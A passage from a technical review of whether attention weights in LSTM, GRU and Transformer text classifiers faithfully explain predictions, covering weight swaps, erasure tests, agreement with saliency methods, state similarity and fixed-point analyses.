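It is also an easy example, because the sigmoid function is almost flat where its output is near 0. The sum inside the sigmoid was originally about −4.6, and it can take any value below −3.9 without changing the prediction by more than 0.01. For a review with a predicted probability of 0.5, the sum would have to stay between −0.04 and 0.04 to keep within the same limit. Alternative attention weights are therefore easier to find for confident predictions than for doubtful ones.

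### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation results convincing and left them alone. They objected to the swaps, for two reasons.

A trained component computes the attention weights from the hidden states, and training adjusted that component together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any trained model would produce those weights. They also had many weights to vary. An average IMDb review has 179, and the output layer reduces them to a single number, so it isn't surprising that many combinations give the same result.

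The other is that a second explanation for the same prediction does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had considered that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, and thought the model should then highlight all of them.

How strong these objections are depends on what people want the heatmap to explain. Someone who says a prediction was negative because one state had a high weight is claiming something about what would have happened with other weights. Setting the weights by hand tests that claim directly, even if the network would never have produced those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accept this. They write that requiring a unique answer makes sense if the question is which inputs are responsible for a prediction. If the goal is only a plausible rationale, they think the requirement is misplaced and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and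 Wallace did not do.

### Does the classifier need attention at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran four tests of their own. In the first, they trained LSTM classifiers on six of the two-way tasks, giving every state the same weight. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detected cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected, and has a maximum of 1. Learned weights scored higher than uniform weights on AG News (0.964 against 0.960), 20 Newsgroups (0.942 against 0.934) and SST (0.831 against 0.822). The gap was larger for IMDb (0.902 against 0.879), anaemia (0.938 against 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 against 0.706).

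If a classifier works equally well with uniform attention weights, we should expect little change in its predictions when those weights change. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the two news tasks from their remaining tests. This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from those tasks, but it doesn't make the heatmaps more reliable. Nobody could tell from a news classifier's heatmap that attention contributed almost nothing, because it would look as informative as any other.

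Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, got a similar result on five datasets. With uniform weights, the accuracy of their LSTM classifiers fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. Three of the datasets involve pairs of texts, such as two questions that may mean the same thing. The small drop on these is surprising because Bibal and colleagues report work by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the learned weights seriously harmed performance on translation and tasks with two texts. The results may differ because Neely and colleagues' classifiers compute the weights for each text without reference to the other, so attention cannot pick out the words in one text that matter for the other.

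### Variation between training runs

To interpret the distance between two heatmaps, we need to know how much heatmaps usually differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained the same classifier from eight random starting points and compared the attention weights. The weights hardly varied on SST. In the diabetes task they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, so the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less surprising than they seem.

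This finding also matters for heatmaps, because if two training runs produce classifiers that do the same job with different attention weights, the heatmap a doctor sees depends on the random starting point. Each heatmap could still be faithful to its own network, since the two networks may work differently. But the doctor could not learn from it which parts of a summary matter for the diagnosis in general.

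### A classifier trained to attend differently

To meet their own objection about weights that no trained model produces, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new LSTM classifiers from end to end. Each one had to match the predictions of an original classifier while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. For a new model $a$ and an original model $b$, training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

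where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention. A single set of learned parameters now has to work for every text in the dataset.

LSTM classifiers with different attention weights can score about as well as the original. On IMDb, one had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights and an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, the divergence was 0.409 and the F1 was the same as the original's, 0.775. On SST, the divergence was 0.514 and the F1 was 0.823, slightly below the original's 0.831. Retraining alone does not explain these divergences, since they were only between 0.04 and 0.10 when training aimed only to match the original's predictions ($\lambda = 0$).

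Greater divergence lowered the F1 score in some tasks. For diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 brought it down to 0.690, whereas on IMDb a divergence of 0.615 did not reduce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is indeed easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, but that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated the effect. In their example, a review praising two actors' "brilliant and moving performances", the text-by-text search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while their retrained classifier still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

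The result supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests, because it supplies the properly trained model their experiment lacked, with the same accuracy and a different heatmap. It still doesn't prove that the original heatmap was unfaithful, because the retrained classifier has different hidden states as well as different weights, and each heatmap may correctly describe its own model.

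### Attention weights as guides for a simpler model

For the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter removed the LSTM and trained a classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours, using attention weights supplied from outside. They reasoned that if the LSTM's weights mark informative words, those weights should help the simpler model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores with weights from different sources. The "adversarial" weights come from LSTMs trained to produce different attention weights, with $\lambda$ at 0.001.

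| Weights given to the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with uniform weights in all four tasks, and better than with the weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversarial weights in three of the tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures real information about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily imitate it.

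This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM. The adversarial IMDb weights gave the word-by-word model an F1 of only 0.700, although the LSTM that produced them scored 0.905. That LSTM may well have put weight on uninformative words whose states contained information from informative ones, and the word-by-word model would find nothing useful at those positions. So the test can reject weights that accurately describe which states an LSTM used. The original weights may also bring in some context of their own, since the LSTM has read the whole text before computing them and can, for example, lower the weight on "good" after "not".

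Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that adversarial weights do exist for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to researchers who look to attention for the one true and faithful account of a model. In a later article for a general audience, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and advised researchers to test attention separately for each task. The two sides are therefore closer on faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest, and neither showed that a high weight on a word means that the LSTM's prediction depended on that word.

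### Can swapping weights show a cause?

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, a causal claim needs a "surgical" intervention, in which the experimenter changes one factor, holds the other relevant factors fixed and sees whether the outcome changes. If A affects C both directly and through B, the experimenter has to hold B fixed to find A's direct effect.

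Grimsley and colleagues argue that no one can isolate the effect of attention weights by changing them alone, because the weights depend on earlier layers that also help cause the prediction. They apply this criticism to Jain and Wallace and to a parallel study that set attention weights to zero. They conclude that attention "by definition" cannot be a causal explanation, and suggest that researchers look for other kinds of explanation. One of their examples is mathematical explanation, such as the proof that nobody can walk over each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once.

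The argument seems too strong for these particular classifiers. Once the hidden states are computed, the prediction depends only on them, the attention weights and the output layer. Jain and Wallace changed only the weights, which looks very much like a surgical intervention. The argument works better against claims about words. A word influences the prediction through its attention weight, its own state and the states of its neighbours, and swapping weights cannot separate these paths.

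Research since then has mostly moved towards more intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) counts Jain and Wallace's results among the reasons researchers stopped relying on pictures of attention and began to switch components off. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) sets a narrower limit on what interventions can show than Grimsley and colleagues do. Changing a component can establish that behaviour depends on it, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does, and other parts of the network may compensate for the change. By that standard, an unchanged prediction after a swap shows that the classifier did not need those exact weights for that text, but does not show what the weights contribute elsewhere.

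### Is agreement a good yardstick?

Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted the correlation results, but Neely and colleagues questioned the reasoning behind them. They argued that if attention fails because it disagrees with other importance measures, those measures should at least agree with each other. They compared several newer methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a neutral input, while LIME masks words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

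In the bidirectional LSTM, the average tau was 0.43 among these methods and 0.18 between them and attention. In DistilBERT, a small Transformer, it was 0.11 among the methods and 0.17 between them and a summary of attention across the layers. If methods were judged by agreement, nearly all of them would fail for the Transformer. Neely and colleagues instead rejected agreement as a criterion, except where the correct ranking is known.

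Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) added in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that rankings can disagree even when heatmaps look alike. For one film-review sentence, almost all the methods highlighted "technically", yet the average tau between their rankings was 0.01 because they ordered the remaining words differently. There may also be no single correct ranking, since it is unclear which of two contradictory words is more important.

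These are good reasons not to treat a low tau as proof that a method is unfaithful, but they count less against the case that Jain and Wallace cared about most. For the LSTM on IMDb reviews, LIME agreed with integrated gradients at 0.65 and with DeepLIFT at 0.59, although LIME works quite differently from the other two. Attention agreed with the three of them at only 0.20 to 0.25. Methods that agree can still share a mistake, but attention clearly differed from the rest. On pairs of questions, LIME and integrated gradients agreed at only 0.21, so low agreement with attention means much less there.

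As an alternative, Neely and colleagues recommended in 2022 that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task at hand, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their 2021 advice to use diagnostic tests designed for the purpose comes closer to testing faithfulness.

### Saliency methods instead of attention

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should use attention to find which input words mattered most to a prediction. They observed that most papers in the debate have this goal, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods exist for that purpose. They typically follow the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, whereas an attention weight comes from one point in the middle, after the LSTM has mixed the words. If gradients are good enough to be the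 standard for judging attention, a developer might as well use them instead. Computing them takes one extra pass through the network and, in common software, about one line of code.

Bastings and Filippova also distinguish a classifier's sensitivity at a position from the contribution of the actual word there. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the word vector, as Ding and colleagues did for translation, estimates the contribution. A classifier can be sensitive at a position where the present word contributes little. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) shows a review in which LIME and gradient times input mark "questionable" as counting against a positive label. Attention gives that word a high weight and ranks "popular"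 even higher. The classifier has no recurrent layer, so this problem is separate from the mixing of words in an LSTM.

The advice is sound for questions about input words, where a method that starts from those words is the better choice, but choosing the method is difficult. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) later tested saliency methods on LSTM and BERT classifiers with artificial clues planted in the text, and some of the most popular configurations performed poorly even on simple clues. In one ordinary film-review sentence, the name "eastwood" ranked as the most important word, the least important or somewhere in between, depending on the method. Bibal and colleagues give two reasons to keep studying attention. Models already learn it in order to perform well, so an explanation based on it would need no extra computation, and the debate has led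 to new training methods that tie each hidden state more closely to its own word.

Bibal and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people agreed closely on whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. This agreement is evidence only that attention weights are plausible as explanations. Models can be trained to show misleading attention maps.

Researchers still use attention heatmaps, sometimes with an added check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and cites both sides of the dispute in support of it. The paper treats the attention weights on sentences as a partial explanation, and tests them by deleting the most heavily weighted sentences and measuring how the predictions change.

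## Removing attended words and sentences from GRU document classifiers

Swapping attention weights leaves every hidden state in the average. A more direct test is to remove the states with the highest weights and check whether the decision changes. Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this test on document classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time.

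They started from the hierarchical attention network, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) had introduced, along with heatmaps, in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. A bidirectional GRU reads the words of each sentence, and an attention layer averages the word states into one vector per sentence. A second bidirectional GRU reads the sentence vectors, and a second attention layer averages its states into a document vector, from which the output layer computes the label.

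Yang and colleagues show a heatmap of a positive restaurant review containing the words "i don't even like scallops", which sound negative on their own. They conclude that the network recognises the review as positive from the context and ignores that sentence. But the states of the neighbouring sentences may still carry its content. The attention weights also seem to have contributed fairly little to accuracy, which fell by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points across six datasets when they trained the network with plain averages instead of attention.

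### Erasing at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers on four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, IMDb film reviews with ten ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five ratings each. Half of the networks are hierarchical and half are "flat", meaning they treat the document as one long sequence of words and have a single attention layer. Each design has three versions, which use a bidirectional GRU encoder, a convolution that combines each item with one or two neighbours on either side, or no encoder. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so they removed sentences from the hierarchical networks and words from the flat ones.

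To remove an item, they first run the network normally and record the label probabilities. They then set the item's attention weight to zero, divide the other weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1, and recompute the average and the label probabilities. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first item changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4. For a removed item $i$ with state $h_i$, the document vector $v$ becomes

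$$v' = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_i}\, h_j = v + \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(v - h_i)$$

The effect of removing an item therefore depends on its weight and on how far its state is from the average $v$. Removing a sentence with a weight of 0.5 can have almost no effect if its state is close to $v$.

The encoder does not run again after a sentence is removed, so the neighbouring states keep whatever that sentence contributed to them. The procedure can therefore show whether attention ranks the states correctly, but not whether it ranks the original words or sentences correctly. Serrano and Smith call this the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet. Jain and Wallace had set a higher standard by comparing attention with the importance of the input words.

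### One item at a time

For each document, Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the item with the highest attention weight with the effect of removing another item chosen at random. Removing the most attended item nearly always changed the label probabilities more. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights.

In the hierarchical GRU networks, however, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Removing the most attended sentence changed it in roughly 9% to 14% of cases. Serrano and Smith found these small effects surprising because the networks typically average the representations of ten or fewer sentences.

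The label may stay the same after the most attended sentence is removed because other sentences support it too. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Each weight could then correctly describe its state's share of the average even though no single state is necessary. A change of label is also a coarse measure, since a very confident prediction can become much less confident without the label changing. But removing the most attended sentence often had nearly the same effect on the label probabilities as removing a random one, even when its weight was 0.4 higher. Redundancy could explain that too, so Serrano and Smith went on to remove several items.

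### Removing items in ranked order

Serrano and Smith removed items from the highest attention weight downwards until the label changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, but even a review of 16 sentences has 65,535 possible sets. Instead, they compared attention with three other rankings: random order, gradient, and gradient times attention weight. The gradient is the rate at which the predicted label's probability rises with an item's attention weight. They left out documents whose label never changed, even after they had removed everything and replaced the average with zeros.

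Attention often did better than the random ranking but worse than the gradient. In ten of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient found a smaller decisive set than attention for over half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. However, in 14 of the 24 networks, removing the single item with the highest attention weight changed the label more often than removing the one with the highest gradient. The gradient's advantage must therefore come from documents that need several removals.

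The gradient has a built-in advantage here because it is positive for a state that supports the predicted label and negative for one that opposes it. If a two-star review contains a sentence of praise with a high attention weight, the attention ranking removes that sentence early, which strengthens the two-star prediction, while the gradient ranking removes it late. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that an item could also be called important if it pushes strongly towards any label, and their test does not measure that. Their result is weaker evidence against attention under this definition, but people usually read the darkest words in a heatmap as reasons for the label the network chose.

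### Support and opposition

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often that reading gets the direction wrong. They take the item with the largest weight in absolute value, remove it, and record the change in the probability of the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

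Here $x^*$ is the removed item. Liu and colleagues count a violation when its weight is positive and $\Delta C$ is negative, which means the network became more confident without the item that supposedly explained its decision. They average the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it from the text, masking it, and setting its attention weight to zero. Their text classifiers have LSTM or convolutional encoders. The table gives the share of violations on two of the datasets.

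| Explanation | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% |
| Weight times gradient | 2% | 3% |
| Weight times sign of gradient | 16% | 18% |
| Weight times size of gradient, without the sign | 15% | 7% |

In nearly a third of the Yelp reviews, then, removing the most attended item made the network more confident. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention weights never being negative. The last row of the table suggests that this is only part of the problem. Those scores are never negative either, yet they produced half as many violations as attention on Yelp and a quarter as many on AG News. So raw attention also tends to put the wrong item first. (The test ignores the size of the change, and a tiny rise in confidence counts as much as a large one.)

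### The reach of the encoder

In the flat GRU networks, Serrano and Smith had to remove a very large share of the words before the label changed, whichever ranking they used. An explanation made up of hundreds of words is of little use, even if it is correct. The label changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, and sooner still without an encoder. The hierarchical networks showed the same pattern more weakly. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith infer that the GRU spreads information from a few informative words across many states.

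Redundancy in the text cannot by itself explain the differences between the encoders, because they all read the same documents. Some of the gap may come from weaker decisions by the networks without an encoder. On Amazon reviews, the flat network was right 56.6% of the time with a GRU and 50.2% without an encoder, and without one even random removals mostly changed the label sooner.

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) used the same kinds of ranking but deleted the words from the text itself. The encoder reads the shortened text, so nothing from a deleted word remains in its neighbours' states. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete to change the label, across five datasets and two forms of attention.

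| Encoder | Ranked by attention | Ranked by gradient | Ranked by attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| GRU | 57% | 46% | 43% |
| Convolution | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Each word separately | 41% | 21% | 17% |

The recurrent classifiers still needed the most deletions, so leaving the encoder's states untouched does not fully explain the pattern. If the information from "waste" has moved to the state at "was", an experimenter who follows a ranking of states will delete "was" and keep "waste". Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to counteract this mixing by scaling each state with a learned score for its word, regardless of context. In the simplest version, the GRU's figure for attention times gradient fell from 43% to 16%, but its figure for attention alone fell only from 57% to 45%.

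Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, report that attention passed erasure tests in their forecasting model, which has no recurrent encoder. Its attention layer works on the latest value and trend of each measured variable, so each weight applies to an identifiable quantity.

### Averages the network never saw in training

Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights because each removal would otherwise shrink the document vector towards zero, which never happens in training. Rescaling guarantees that the output layer receives a weighted average of hidden states. The network would normally produce each of these states, because the encoder has read the complete text.

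The average may still be unlike most of those the output layer received in training, because after many removals it consists entirely of states to which the trained attention layer gave almost no weight. This matters most for the flat GRU networks, where the label often changed only after many removals. The problem affects the single-item test less, except where one item held nearly all the weight.

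Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when training has never covered inputs of this kind, the size of the change in output may depend on accidents such as the random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. The removal still certainly caused the change in the given trained network. They therefore propose training the classifier on shortened texts as well, with 50% to 95% of the tokens removed at random. This lowered the accuracy of their Transformer classifiers by 0.7 percentage points on average. Serrano and Smith did not train their networks this way, so their counts of late removals are less certain than their single-item results.

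### Plausible attention in a sentiment classifier

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) tried to repair attention by training it to match human judgement. Their model was a bidirectional LSTM that classifies how one person or group in a sentence feels about another person or thing. Their main dataset was MPQA, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked the words that express the feeling. Zhong and colleagues added a training penalty for attention that strayed from those words. Accuracy on sentences known to express an attitude rose from 62.4% to 68.7%, and crowd workers judged the resulting attention a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time.

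To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and found the one whose absence lowered the classifier's confidence most. They then went down the attention ranking until they reached that word, which took 17 words on average. The words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total attention. The attention was plausible, but by this test it was poorly faithful.

They also describe 0.688 as worse than chance, which they expect to give 0.5. That baseline is right only if attention is spread evenly. If one word in a ten-word sentence has 0.9 of the attention, the words with more attention than a randomly picked word will hold about 0.85 of the total on average. The 0.688 result therefore shows that attention was a poor guide, but not that it was systematically wrong.

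The same training worked much better on a smaller dataset about who helps or harms whom. When the prediction was correct, finding the most influential word required checking about two words instead of eight. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the annotations averaged under two words in this dataset and over four in MPQA. An annotated phrase like "dissatisfaction over" may include a word the classifier doesn't need.

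### A removal test with two outcomes

In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) applied a removal test to a non-recurrent detector of fake speech. The detector combines a Transformer speech encoder with an attention layer, in which six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements attend to 13 of the encoder's layers. Won zeroed these encoder layers one at a time within the attention layer and checked whether removing those with the highest attention weights raised the error rate most.

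The rank correlation was +0.62 for replayed recordings of real voices. For synthetic speech it was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. The attention map was almost perfectly stable when Won resampled the data, but this stability was not evidence that the map was faithful.

Another of Won's experiments helps explain the difference. Removing the attention layer's output raised the error rate for replayed speech from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. Since the detector handled synthetic speech better without this output, the attention weights probably don't identify the layers that detecting it depends on.

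Won warns that neighbouring layers overlap, so the test may not detect the loss of one, and that the synthetic-speech result could reflect the test being too insensitive. The method also lacks Serrano and Smith's safeguard. Under Won's equations, a zeroed layer still receives a share of the attention but contributes nothing, which shrinks the average passed to the classifier.

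## Why attention weights over LSTM states can often be shuffled

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained LSTM classifiers and found that many predictions barely changed. This would be expected if the hidden states of a text were nearly interchangeable. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues measured how similar the states are, then trained LSTMs whose states differ more.

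### Hidden states that point the same way

Because attention weights are positive and sum to 1, the weighted average lies among the states. If the states are close together, so are all their possible averages.

Suppose a text has two hidden states with two entries each, and the output layer subtracts the second entry of the average from the first. In other words, its readout vector is (1, −1). The table gives the resulting score before and after swapping the weights:

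| Hidden states | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0) | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In the top row, the average moves only from (0.99, 0.91) to (0.91, 0.99). After the sigmoid function, the probability of a positive label falls from 52% to 48% in the top row and from 69% to 31% in the bottom row.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all $n$ states in the text:

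$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\Big(h_i,\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j\Big)$$

Two vectors with a cosine of 1 point the same way, and two with a cosine of 0 are at right angles. The top pair has a conicity of 0.999, and the bottom pair has a conicity of 0.71.

Across 14 tasks, most of them Jain and Wallace's, the average conicity of an LSTM's hidden states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. The random value depends mainly on the length of the text, because $n$ equally long vectors at right angles have a conicity of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.23 for 19 words and 0.02 for 2,000. The LSTM's states were much more alike than random vectors in both hospital summaries (0.46 and 0.61) and tweets (0.77).

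The lower figures only loosely fit Mohankumar and colleagues' description of the states as lying in a "narrow cone". A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees from the mean, and 0.43 to about 65 degrees.

Conicity alone also doesn't determine whether shuffling will matter. With a readout of (10, −10), the top pair in the example would give 0.8 and −0.8 despite being almost identical. With a readout of (1, 1), the bottom pair would give 1 under any weights. The diabetes task is a real example of the first case. Its states had a higher conicity (0.61) than those for anaemia or Amazon reviews, yet it was the task where Jain and Wallace found that shuffling often changed the prediction a lot.

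The similarity between states may also explain why punctuation receives so much attention. In Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. The figures were 10.5% and 34.0% for Amazon reviews, and 11.6% and 23.0% for pairs of questions from Quora. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that this makes the heatmaps less plausible, and suggest that the states summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words. Their LSTM reads from left to right, so the state at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it. A heatmap that highlights the full stop could then correctly show which states the classifier used.

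### The prediction each state would give alone

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rearranged the output of the classifier in a way that gets closer to the reason for the harmless shuffles. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the score before the sigmoid function is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t + b)$$

Each bracket on the right is the score the classifier would give if all the attention fell on that one state. If every bracket equals 3, the result is 3 whatever the weights are, even if the states differ greatly in directions orthogonal to $\theta$.

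In ordinary bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, the probability that each state would give to the predicted label on its own averaged 0.887 on AG News, 0.811 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.712 on SST, 0.625 on IMDb and 0.568 on anaemia, where 0.5 would be neutral. In one plotted film-review sentence, the states of most words give nearly the same probability as the full prediction, so a heatmap of such a sentence ranks states that nearly all favour the same label.

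Shuffling the trained attention weights lowered the F1 score by 3.9 points on AG News, 5.0 on SST, 13.4 on IMDb and 22.4 on anaemia. The drop grows as the average probability per state falls, as we would expect from the formula. 20 Newsgroups is an exception, with a drop of 14.1 points. The larger drops also show that shuffling is not always harmless in ordinary LSTMs. On diabetes, where a few words determine the label, any change to the weights reduced F1 to 0.

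Stacking more LSTM layers made shuffling less harmful. On IMDb the drop was 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these runs preliminary, but the trend makes sense if each layer mixes the words further. They also found that states tended to share the answer only when the classifier was confident. On texts where it was not, the ordinary and modified networks looked much alike.

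### Running totals in sentiment networks

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) may explain why training produces states that nearly all carry the answer. The paper uses fixed-point analysis to study recurrent classifiers of film and restaurant reviews. This method examines where the hidden state comes to rest instead of plotting gates or single units.

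If $F$ is the network's update rule, so that $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, a fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero. To find approximate fixed points, they started from states that the network visits on real reviews, and adjusted each state by gradient descent to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

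Here $N$ is the number of entries in the state. They kept about 500 points per network with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

where $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point, and the two matrices hold the rates at which the new state changes with the old state and with the input. The eigenvectors of $J^{\text{rec}}$ are directions in which a displacement is simply multiplied by a number $\lambda$ at each step. If $\lambda$ is 0.999, 84% of the displacement remains after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it is gone within a few words.

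In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the fixed points lay along a line. Nearly all displacements away from the line died out quickly, but displacements along it lasted about 1,000 words. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The readout vector, which turns the last hidden state into a prediction, pointed along the same line. The network in effect kept a running total of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same arrangement in four kinds of recurrent network and on three datasets, with an exception among the simple ungated networks.

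The approximation has limits. A single linear step was off by only about 10%, but the errors built up over a review, and a classifier made only of linear steps was much less accurate than the real LSTM. A running total also ignores word order, but the gated networks did slightly better on Yelp than a classifier that only counts words (95.8% for a GRU against 93.4%).

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, traced part of the difference to words like "not" and "extremely". These words push the state off the line for five to ten steps, during which the network processes the next words differently. Much of this displacement is at right angles to the line, so it has little effect on the readout. Two states can therefore give the same prediction on their own but lead the network to process the following words differently,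 and shuffling attention weights would not reveal that difference.

When the network classifies topics instead of sentiment, the line becomes a larger shape. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that with three news topics the states fill a rough triangle. The word "football" moves the state towards the corner for sport, while most words barely move it. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still describes this gathering of evidence as the common mechanism of recurrent text classifiers.

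Running totals may make the states of an attention classifier alike, though this is an inference that none of these works tested. For example, suppose a classifier reads "the soup was delicious and the bread was warm" from left to right, counting "delicious" as 2, "warm" as 1 and every other word as 0. The total is 2 from "delicious" until "warm" raises it to 3. The states at "and the bread was" therefore all carry a score of 2, although those words are neutral.

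The effect would be stronger in a bidirectional network. If the network kept a perfect running total in each direction and the readout added the two, the state at each word would carry the total for the whole text plus that word's own value, because both directions count it. That gives 5 at "delicious", 4 at "warm" and 3 everywhere else. Any set of attention weights would then yield a score between 3 and 5, so the classifier would always call the sentence positive.

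This account has two problems. The networks in the fixed-point studies had no attention and predicted from the last hidden state, so they had to carry the total to the end. An attention layer can do the adding itself, so the LSTM has less need to carry a total. Perfect totals would also make attention weights easiest to shuffle on long reviews, since one word adds little to a large total, yet Tutek and Šnajder found larger drops on IMDb than on the single sentences of SST. Partial totals that fade or cover only a stretch of the text would fit both findings better.

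### LSTMs trained to keep their states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making the states less alike. The Orthogonal LSTM changes the architecture. It computes a provisional state $\hat{h}_t$ by the usual equations and then removes the part of it that points in the direction of the earlier states:

$$\bar{h}_t = \sum_{i<t} h_i \qquad\qquad h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}{\bar{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}\,\bar{h}_t$$

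If the earlier states add up to (1, 0) and the provisional state is (0.9, 1.0), the new state is (0, 1.0). The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary equations but adds the conicity of the states, multiplied by a constant (0.5 for most tasks), to the error that training minimises. The network can still produce similar states where they improve its predictions enough.

The table gives conicity and accuracy in per cent for some of the tasks. The last column is for a network with attention but no recurrence.

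| Task | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, Diversity | Conicity, Orthogonal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Diversity | Accuracy, Orthogonal | Accuracy, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
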